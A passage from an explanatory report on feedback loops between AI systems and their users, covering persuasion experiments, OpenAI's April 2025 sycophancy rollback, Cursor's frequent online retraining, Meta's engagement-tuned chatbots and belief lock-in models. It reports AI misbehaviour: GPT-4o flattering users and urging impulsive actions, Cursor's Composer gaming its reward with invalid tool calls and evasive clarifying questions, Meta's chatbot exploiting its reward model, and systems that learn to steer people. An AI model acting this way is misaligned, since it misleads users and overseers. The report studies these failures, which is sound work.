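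*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, is the closest thing to an experiment on slow drift. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

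Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of chatbots quietly changing their users' politics, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise contrasts the strong effects in studies with a lack of evidence for them in everyday use.

The eight-week result is less informative about speed. In the linear equations, a weaker push produces a smaller final change but takes just as long, so a small effect after eight weeks may mean that people respond weakly, slowly or both. If the effect kept growing at a constant rate, covert argument would need about 85 weeks to match one open conversation, but the effect might also have levelled off in the first week. The true effect might even be zero, since with three equal groups, chance differences of about 0.04 standard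 deviations would not be unusual before any adjustment for people's earlier views.

The chatbot in this experiment also pushed in a fixed direction, against what the person already thought. A system that learns from its users is more likely to give them more of what they already favour, and to push harder as they respond. The experiment did not include this feedback loop. It also covered only one policy, and people may adopt a taste in music or a habit of asking the chatbot first much more readily than they change their minds about economics.

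There is some evidence that agreement moves political attitudes less than disagreement does. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a chatbot tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects like housing and immigration. People's confidence in their views fell by about four points when the chatbot argued against those views, but did not rise when it argued in favour. If that held over months of use, the loop gain for political confidence would be small, but a few rounds of conversation are not enough to show whether it would hold.

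### What remains after the exposure ends

In that experiment, the drop in confidence was still there when the researchers asked again up to 21 days later. A short conversation can therefore have effects that last thousands of times longer than the conversation, and a designer who slows the chatbot down afterwards is too late to prevent them.

Other effects disappear. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) describes an evaluation that found past attempts to reduce hostility between parties had only fleeting effects. This could happen in at least two ways: people may return to their old attitude by themselves, or everything else they see and hear may push them back to it. The senior researcher favours the second explanation and blames political and media systems that reward outrage. The distinction matters for a model because the speed of the return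 is a property of the person only in the first case.

A correction can reverse a change in belief that might not fade by itself. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the model was instructed to promote the theory, people's belief in it rose substantially, but a later correction reversed the increase. The study doesn't show whether the belief would have faded without the correction. It does suggest that an operator who wants to repair a harmful shift should do more than remove its cause.

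### Why each kind of study misses something

It is hard to measure how quickly opinions respond because the randomised experiments end too soon, and records that cover years don't show what caused a change. Liu and colleagues describe an influential analysis of 349 YouTube channels and nearly six million people who commented on them. People who commented on milder contrarian channels were more likely to comment later on extreme ones. The comments can't show whether the videos changed these people or whether they were already heading that way and used YouTube to find what they wanted. Another analysis found that people often reached political videos through links on other sites rather than through recommendations.

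Selection can also make drift look faster than it is. Suppose half of a platform's users love cooking clips, half are indifferent, and the indifferent half leaves over a year. The average user then likes cooking clips much more than at the start, although no one's taste has changed.

Even a perfect year-long experiment on separate individuals would miss changes that spread from person to person. When a thousand people get a calmer feed, their friends still see the hostile posts, and the politicians who write such posts lose almost none of their audience. If a platform calmed everyone's feed, those politicians might change their tone and friends might influence one another, so the total effect could be larger and slower than the effect on any one person. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities to measure that total effect.

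The remaining gap in the evidence is due more to the length of the studies than to their methods. A platform could change its ranking and keep it fixed for a year, survey the same people every month, then restore the old ranking and survey them for another year. The first year would show how fast people's habits and opinions change, and the second would show whether the change reverses.

Most times in the table are therefore only the times by which a change was visible. A blank means no cited study measured it.

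| Behaviour | Measured response time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rating songs, after an explanation of what the algorithm tracks | Change visible within 5 minutes | Cen and colleagues |
| Working out what an algorithm tracks without an explanation | | |
| Opinion on a policy, after open argument | Change visible after one conversation | Velez and colleagues |
| Learning to control a new brain decoder | Several days | Dadarlat and colleagues |
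| Warmth towards the other party | Change visible after 7 days | Piccardi and colleagues |
| Accounts followed, and opinions on current issues | Change visible after 7 weeks; no reversal in 7 weeks, in a different group | Gauthier and colleagues |
| Loss of cognitive skills that people stop using | Half-life of weeks to months | Frigerio and colleagues |
| Habit of opening an app at a certain time | | |
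| Taste for a kind of content | | |
| Party identity | | |

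## What happens when language models are updated from their users' reactions?

When developers update a language model from its users' reactions, the model gets better at whatever those reactions reward. This has mostly made suggestions more useful in a code editor, but it made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. Users also adapt to the model. They settle on ways of phrasing their requests within a few sessions, and they write different requests when given a better model. No one has yet proven that the beliefs of users and models also reinforce each other from one release to the next.

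### Four clocks

A deployed language model's behavior changes on at least four timescales. Within a conversation, its parameters stay fixed, but each reply depends on the text so far, so a complaint can change the next reply. Many chatbots also store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. Some developers use feedback from live use to adjust the parameters every few hours or weeks. Developers also release a new model every few months.

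Which side is faster depends on the clock and on what the user is changing.

| What changes in the system | How often | Against phrasing habits (3 to 5 sessions) | Against unused skills (weeks to months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies within a conversation | Every message | System faster | System faster |
| Stored memory | Roughly every session | Similar speeds | System faster |
| Parameters, from live feedback | 1.5 hours to about a month | Either | System usually faster |
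| The model itself | Every few months | Users faster | Similar speeds |

The second column gives update intervals, which are only a rough guide to response times.

The evidence is thinnest for the first two clocks. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how a user's comments on the model's output, such as "I like this sentence", build up in the conversation and narrow what the model does next, but it reports no measurements. *BeliefShift* (2026) tests whether chatbots with memory update when a user has really changed their mind, or simply drift towards whatever the user last said. Its conversations combine human-written and program-generated scenarios, so it tests the chatbot's side of the loop and can't show how quickly real users respond.

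### Five days of flattery

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

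Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher total score as long as the thumbs signal has less than 40% of the weight. If that weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead.

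OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The new version praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

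Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small random group. OpenAI chose to rely on the A/B test rather than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

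### Was it a failure of speed or of objective?

GPT-4o flattered its users mostly because of its training objective. If OpenAI had trained the model on the same mixture of rewards and released it a year later, it would still have flattered them. With a reward that penalised flattery, OpenAI could have updated the model every day without this problem.

But the objective was wrong partly because of timing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer seconds after reading it. Dependence on a chatbot's approval, or a bad decision the chatbot encouraged, takes far longer to appear. Training on these ratings alone is the first step of the quasi-static approximation, because it treats the user as someone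 who will feel the same way next month. OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's A/B test favoured the new version, so slower updates would have helped only if the company had used the extra time to measure something else. Once the problem was known, being able to act quickly was useful because it limited the full rollout to a few days.

OpenAI's accounts of the episode describe only one trip around the feedback loop, though it is sometimes taken as an example of a runaway one. Users' clicks changed the model, and the company withdrew it before retraining on the reactions of people who had got used to being flattered, so nobody knows the loop gain. The next round of clicks would make the model more flattering if people came to expect praise and punished its absence, but less flattering if they tired of it. Memory might make the loop stronger for some users.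 OpenAI saw cases where it made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its Tab model on live feedback far more often. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that deploying a version and collecting enough data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Their method needs fresh data because it uses people's reactions to the current model's suggestions to estimate how to improve that model. Reactions to an older version would bias the estimate.

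In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and programmers accepted 28% more of those they saw. Multiplying the two figures (0.79 × 1.28) shows that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The gain came almost entirely from fewer interruptions.

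In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that they can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing each one. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

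Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. It acts by issuing tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed from their monitoring that it was editing less and changed the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

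At five hours per version, a model can go through more than 30 updates in a week, so anyone who checks for gaming weekly will find it late. Jackson and colleagues see a compensating advantage in live use, because people trying to get work done won't put up with a model that cheats, so each attempt to cheat helps reveal a bug. This is plausible for broken commands, because programmers can see that the task isn't finished. Flattery is harder to catch this way, since the people it misleads may click the thumbs-up.

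Even a two-hour cycle is slow compared with the seconds programmers take to accept or reject a suggestion, but it is very fast compared with changes in their ability to write code unaided. Neither Cursor report measures that ability, and it can't be inferred from whether edits survive in the codebase. The cycle may also slow down without any change in Cursor's training. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work longer on their own and get user feedback only every few hours or less often.

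### Monthly updates at Meta

Meta's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, change more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions deployed between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Meta tested each for seven days against the version then in use, and seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the chatbots) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them when they did).

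Like OpenAI, Meta had data on thumbs-up clicks, but it used the clicks mainly to help choose training examples. The main reward came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two replies paid annotators would prefer. Nie and colleagues considered users' behaviour too noisy to be the main reward.

Training could also game the annotators' preferences. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure fell to 43.7%. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The replies also used many more emojis. Since then, Meta has treated a figure above 65% as a warning of overfitting, which here means exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of improving the conversation.

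One reason for updating often is that the reward model goes out of date. A version trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own period, but on only 57.2% of those collected less than a month later, when guessing would have scored 50%. This was probably because the new conversations and replies differed from the older model's training data, not because people's tastes had changed. A reward model trained on data up to late December still scored 74.2% on the September comparisons, which would be surprising if preferences had reversed. Training the chatbot on conversations with its latest version, instead of earlier ones, also raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

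Seven-day tests can't show how months of use affect people. Nie and colleagues list preachiness and needless refusals among their main response metrics, but not flattery or dependence.

Other developers are moving towards shorter cycles. In February 2026, Elon Musk announced weekly updates for a version of xAI's chatbot Grok, according to KOCPC's *Musk officially announced that the public beta version of Grok 4.2* (2026). Researchers are also looking for richer signals than clicks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on users' follow-up messages by comparing its original answer with the answer it would have given if it had seen the follow-up first. This improved results on standard benchmarks, but the training data were recorded conversations, so the people in them never used the improved model. Even in 2026, *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*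 (2026) describes the usual approach as offline, with the deployed model learning nothing from its use.

### How people adapt to a better model

Part of the gain from a better model depends on people changing what they ask for. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much by randomly assigning 1,893 people to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model silently rewrote each request. Each person had 25 minutes and at least ten tries to reproduce a target picture by describing it in writing.

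People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target image than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote descriptions that were 24% longer, and the difference grew with each attempt. To separate the model's contribution from the users', the researchers ran the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. The change of model alone produced 51% of the improvement. Nearly all the rest came from differences in the descriptions people wrote for DALL-E 3. Those descriptions gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2, which evidently couldn't use the extra detail.

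The even split is uncertain. The P value for the users' share (0.024) implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so users could have contributed a small part of the total gain or most of it. Each person in the experiment also used only one model, so the result shows how quickly people learn to use the model they are given but not how easily they give up habits from an earlier one.

Comparing two models by replaying old requests can miss much of the new model's benefit, because the test doesn't let users adapt their requests to the new model. Automatically rewriting requests for users is also risky. It cancelled 58% of the advantage of DALL-E 3, often because it added details that the person hadn't asked for and that weren't in the target picture.

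### What happens to habits when the model is replaced?

Outside the laboratory, people soon stop experimenting with how they phrase requests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 users of WildChat, a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. New kinds of tasks kept appearing at a steady rate, but the average user settled on two to four ways of phrasing them within about five sessions. Words that people used in their first five sessions, such as "please" or "can you", were 6 to 49 times as common in their later requests as in those of people who hadn't used them early. Part of that difference reflects the people themselves, since a polite person says "please" both early and late. The researchers estimated that early use still mattered after allowing for this, but they acknowledge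 that they can't establish cause from logs.

A new model seems to disrupt these habits. Zhu and colleagues compared the requests of 246 people before and after they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were phrased much alike, but their first requests to GPT-4 differed from those by about as much as a beginner's requests differ from one another. The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration. However, they measured the distance between old and new requests, and someone who switched directly from one fixed style to another would show the same difference. These people had also chosen to try the new model, so they may have been unusually willing to experiment.

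In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a more typical group, about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Over six months, the average person changed very little. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, and the share of completed tasks rose by at most 2%. The user base as a whole changed about three times as much, mainly because people who joined later behaved differently from the start.

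When logs from different years differ, the cause may be a change in who uses the system rather than users adapting to it. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found that the 2025 prompts were less likely to spell out the action the user wanted, by 14.9 percentage points. They suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. That may be so, but the shift could also come from newcomers who never spelled things out.

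Hicke and Tomlinson describe users' habits as sticky, but their results would also be expected if users had finished adapting to a model that wasn't changing much. The flat averages therefore can't show whether these users would have taken a week or a year to adjust to a very different model.

After a model is updated, how to phrase prompts is probably the easiest thing for users to relearn. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, some users complained that their usual prompts no longer worked as well, and others that they had lost a companion. Zhu and colleagues note that people missed the old model's warmer and more effusive style, which was part of what OpenAI had set out to reduce. A person can find a new way to ask for a summary in a few sessions, but there is no reason to expect them to get over losing a companion as quickly. The people who mind most are the ones who complain,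 so we can't tell from complaints how common either problem was.

### Beliefs that circulate between users and models

The slowest feedback loop spans successive training rounds. Models learn from what people write and prefer, people pick up beliefs from the models, and the next models learn from those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief.

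In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly measures it, with random errors. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates. They therefore count their evidence twice and report the result to the AI, which includes it in the next announcement.

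Two weights determine what happens. The AI gives each person's reported evidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means taking it at face value. A round trip therefore multiplies old evidence by

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

which plays the role of the loop gain. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. With both at 0.11, it is 1.21, and after 20 round trips the earliest evidence counts about 45 times over. New measurements arrive too slowly to catch up, so chance errors at the beginning decide what everyone ends up believing. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if the product is at most 1 and fail to do so, with probability 1, if it is higher. (The printed theorem refers to people's private estimates, which always converge in this model. It must mean the combined ones.)

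Lock-in among a hundred people at weights of 0.11 depends on the AI adding up the evidence from its users without giving each one less weight as their number grows. If it averages its users instead, so that λ₁ is 1 divided by their number, the product is just λ₂. Beliefs then lock in only if people count the AI's evidence at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop work against lock-in.

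The people and the AI both update once per round, so the model doesn't represent a difference in speed. As with other reinforcing loops, releasing language models less often should delay lock-in but not prevent it.

The researchers also simulated the process with 100 agents that held opinions on four contested topics from Reddit and consulted a central authority that summarised what they all believed. A small language model simulated both the agents and the authority. On each topic, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. Because their instructions specified how far to trust the authority, the result is evidence about how language models behave when told to defer, and only indirect evidence about people.

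### What the chat logs can establish

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat. They extracted the concepts from people's messages, selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the hypothesis is right, variety should fall over time, and the decline should steepen whenever a new version of the model replaces an old one.

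The first prediction had mixed results, with variety falling among users of GPT-4 but rising among users of GPT-3.5. The second had more support. On the researchers' main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes, though several alternative measures showed no significant change at the last GPT-3.5 update. The researchers then looked at the most active 1% of users individually, to rule out the possibility that different people had arrived. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not one of them (P = 0.07).

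Even a clear change in the trend's slope would be weak evidence of causation. A new version differs from the old one in its abilities as well as its training data, and in the image experiment, people wrote different requests for a more capable model. Someone who starts using GPT-4 for code may mention fewer moral or political ideas without having changed their views. The concepts in a prompt are also a poor guide to its writer's beliefs, because people ask about views they reject.

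Another problem is that WildChat's users may not be typical. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, although Qiu and colleagues describe the dataset as free of self-selection bias. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that many of the conversations look like automated requests. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 such conversations, but that doesn't make the remaining users typical. Their argument depends on those users being roughly typical, because OpenAI may never have trained on WildChat's own conversations.

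Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run. A company could retrain one copy of a model on its users' recent conversations and another on an equal amount of older data, then randomly assign people to the copies and repeat the process for several rounds. If beliefs narrowed only among users of the first copy, the feedback loop would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to ask people directly what they believe, because people may not notice the change. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes someone who starts by exploring arguments with a chatbot and ends up sharing its political claims without checking them.

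## Can designers restore the gap, and what does it cost?

Designers can restore the gap by updating less often, or do without it by predicting how people will respond. They can also help people catch up sooner by keeping updates consistent with what users have learned or by explaining what has changed. Less frequent updates leave errors in place longer, and prediction gives a system the means to steer its users. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from simulated people. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has built a dataset by deploying different models and recording how a real population responded to each.

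### Waiting for people to settle

Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, propose an algorithm that waits between updates while people adapt. They assume that the gap between people's current behaviour and their settled response shrinks by a fixed share each period. If a share λ of the gap remains after one period, λⁿ remains after n periods.

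In each epoch of the algorithm, the operator holds its decision fixed for n periods, samples people's behaviour at the end, and moves the decision a small step in the direction that should reduce its loss. In one version, the operator knows roughly how behaviour depends on the decision. In the other, it sees only its own loss and has to experiment with small random changes, like the slow spam-filter operator that Zrnic and colleagues studied.

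Both versions converge to the decision with the lowest loss once people have responded. Halving the typical distance from that decision takes about four times as many periods if the operator knows how people respond, and 16 times as many if it doesn't. The error from people's unfinished response shrinks with λⁿ, so each tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 response times to every epoch.

An operator that wants only a stable point can keep updating its model while people adapt. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021), the operator deploys a new model after every sample. If the update steps shrink at the right rate, the expected squared distance from the stable point falls in proportion to one over the number of updates. This result requires the same condition on how strongly people respond as the original retraining theorem. In a simulation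 with credit data, slower adaptation by applicants delayed convergence only slightly. The shrinking steps create the timescale gap, but they make the model gradually stop responding to new changes. The stable point may also be much worse for the operator than the best decision.

In some fields, the gap exists without designers having to create it. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) gives the example of drug efficacy estimates, which researchers can update only after lengthy clinical trials.

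### San Francisco's parking prices

Ray and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot that adjusted street parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. On one block of Beach Street, the price rose from $3 to $4.25 an hour and occupancy fell from 60.6% to 41.1%. The researchers drew a straight line through those two points, which implies that each extra dollar lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points. They then simulated drivers who respond to prices according to that line, but with a delay.

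In the simulation, the algorithm brought the block to its 70% target at a lower price than the city had charged. The line alone implies this result, since reaching 70% from 60.6% requires a price of about $2.40. The test shows that the algorithm can find that price in a model of the block, but not how real drivers would have reacted.

On one block of Hawthorne Street, the fitted line implies that a higher price attracts more drivers, perhaps because demand grew while the city was raising prices. Occupancy there was about 90%, so the algorithm cut the price to reduce it. An algorithm that waits for people to adapt will still move in the wrong direction if its model of them is wrong.

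### How long is long enough?

Ray and colleagues estimated λ for each block from the weekly occupancy after each price change. Their estimates imply that drivers needed more than eight weeks to settle, although the team judged eight weeks to be enough. The last two columns below follow from their values of λ.

| Block | λ per week | Response time | Old behaviour left after 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
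| Folsom Street 600 | 0.793 | 4 weeks | 16% |
| Hawthorne Street 0 | 0.853 | 6 weeks | 28% |
| Beach Street 600 | 0.959 | 24 weeks | 72% |
| Beach Street 500 | 0.993 | 142 weeks | 95% |
| Folsom Street 500 | 0.996 | 250 weeks | 97% |

The response times on the two Folsom Street blocks differ by a factor of almost 60, but the paper describes the blocks as adjusting at similar rates because the estimates, 0.793 and 0.996, look similar. Drivers on one block would need nearly five years to get used to a price, which is hard to believe, so the estimates probably reflect noise more than habit. The fitting procedure also assumes that drivers have fully adjusted by the last week before each price change, which the estimates contradict.

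The simulated results still looked good because the goal was an occupancy target. An operator aiming for 70% keeps adjusting prices until occupancy reaches 70%, so misjudging how drivers respond mostly changes how long this takes. The version that received only its own loss as feedback even did better with weekly price changes than with longer waits, because it had more chances to experiment.

For other goals, such as maximizing revenue, measuring too early can lead to the wrong price. Suppose a garage would be full if parking were free and empty at $10 an hour, with occupancy falling in a straight line in between. The price that earns the most is $5, which brings in $2.50 an hour per space. If the owner tests small price changes but measures the results after only 28% of the change in demand has happened, customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are. Each test then appears to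 justify moving toward about $7.80, where the price settles and brings in about $1.70 an hour per space.

A better way to estimate the response time is to move a random group of users to a new model, keep a control group on the old one, and leave both models unchanged. The operator tracks the difference between the groups and fits a curve with two unknowns, the final difference and how fast the groups approach it. The experiment has to run until the curve visibly flattens, because early results can't distinguish a small, fast change from a large, slow one, as in the one-week experiment with less hostile posts.

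The operator also has to track the behaviour it cares about, not just clicks. If users influence one another, the control group will change too, which hides part of the response.

If the estimate is too short, a reinforcing loop that will run away can look safe, as in the example by Brown and colleagues. When people push back instead, a partial response can steady the loop, so a short estimate harms stability less than it harms the choice of where to settle.

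### Calculating the rest of the response

Izzo and colleagues offer a way to avoid most of the waiting. Their method uses recent deployments to estimate how much people's behaviour changes in response to the current model and how much of it carries over from the previous period. For a single number, the full response is then

full response = first-period response / (1 − carry-over)

On Beach Street, a one-dollar increase would lower occupancy by about 0.64 points in the first week, and 95.9% of the old behaviour would carry over. Dividing 0.64 by the remaining 4.1% (0.041) gives the full drop of about 16 points, so there is no need to wait two years to observe it.

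In one simulation, people needed 64 deployments to lose 99% of their old behaviour. The method got close to the best model within 50, while methods that waited out the delay or ignored it did worse. In a simulated contest with spammers, the method found the best filter in six deployments, while ordinary gradient-based retraining settled on a filter with about 10% higher loss.

The division is risky when people adapt slowly. If the operator estimates the carry-over as 0.98 instead of 0.959, the calculated response doubles to 32 points. The theoretical guarantee is also weak, because halving the bound on the remaining error can take 32 times as many deployments. The method also assumes that each model leads to one settled pattern of behaviour, whatever came before it. The experiment on X suggests that this assumption can fail, because people who followed new accounts under the algorithm may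 keep following them after it is switched off.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when an operator has to learn from real people who take impractically long to settle. They also point out that even if the operator can predict the settled response perfectly, the model that will be best in two years may be a poor one until then, so the operator needs a series of intermediate models.

### Anticipating people instead of outrunning them

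A system that can predict how people will respond to it doesn't need either side to stay fixed while the other adapts. Suppose the travel time on a road, in minutes, is 50 minus 1.5 times the published forecast, because a bad forecast keeps drivers away. If an app first publishes 22 and then repeatedly retrains on the resulting travel times, it publishes 17, then 24.5, then about 13, and the swings keep growing. An app that accounts for drivers' response can solve for the forecast that comes true, which is 20, and publish it immediately.

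The prediction can be rough. If the app estimates the loop gain at 1.2, then after publishing 22 and observing 17 it will publish 19.7, and the true travel time will be 20.4. The app is in effect using the loop gain to set the size of a partial step.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built a robot that anticipates a partner whose reactions vary. It estimates what its partner is currently trying to do and what rule they use to change their mind, and it allows for that rule to change as well. Earlier methods treated everyone as responding to the same action in the same way. In one experiment, each person and the robot added blocks to their own towers over 30 interactions, and the robot scored points when the towers matched. In another, people played tag against the robot. The robot earned higher rewards than the best earlier methods in both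 experiments.

The same prediction lets the robot influence people. It gets more reward for blocks that it can reach easily, so it learns actions that lead its partner to pick those blocks. This behaviour follows from maximising reward over repeated interactions with someone whose reactions the robot can predict, and Parekh and Losey did not program it. The machine that tuned its rule against a human in the cursor game also benefited from predicting how the person would react.

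This is harmless in a tower game, but a recommender can pursue its objectives in the same way. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a recommender that accounts for how a user's choices change over time, and one of its objectives is to raise the expected price the user pays. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the best model by their measure may be one that makes people easy to classify, which may not be good for those people, but they add that it can also be good for both sides.

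A designer can avoid deliberate steering by having an app work out which forecast will come true and publish it, without ranking possible futures by profit. The app then aims for the stable point instead of the optimal one. It still influences people, since a feed can be stable after it has narrowed its viewer's taste to cooking clips.

### Updates that keep what users have learned

People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose system predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy and is reliable for elderly patients. A new version is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom the doctor still trusts it.

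They tested this in a game with online workers. Each worker saw 150 objects, one at a time, and an AI called Marvin labelled each as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

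After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin made errors only on a subset of the objects it used to get wrong, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin also got some objects wrong that it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results. Teams with the incompatible update did worse than they would have with no update, because workers had to learn the pattern of errors again.

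The payments made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would gain only 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, while wrongly accepting a single recommendation costs 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose a harsh penalty to imitate high-stakes work, so the result applies best where the loss from one mistake far exceeds the gain from one success. Performance also stabilised again after the disruption, so a single incompatible update does only temporary harm. But if the next update arrives before workers have recovered, they never get the benefit of either.

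Ordinary retraining does little to preserve compatibility with the old model. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The models trained on more data were better overall, but they got right only 40–76% of the cases that the earlier models had got right. The remedy is to penalise new errors during training, which amounts to giving extra weight to the examples the old model got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing for near-perfect compatibility reduced accuracy more.

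Later work has refined the idea without removing the trade-off. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tunes the penalty to each user's history. In one test, which used categories of people such as husbands and wives in place of individual users, the gain ranged from about 4% to 60%. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found that an update can make more than 60% of results worse, especially when the new model is only slightly better overall. The figure is high partly because any small drop in score can count as a failure in tasks like summarising. A small add-on trained for compatibility reduced the problem and kept most of the gains. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to tell from a model's output which answers an update will break, so users may have to test a new version on their own tasks.

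Compatibility has another limit when the world has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that an update meant to correct for new data can't correct much if it must agree with the old model. The developer may also lack the correct answers needed to measure compatibility.

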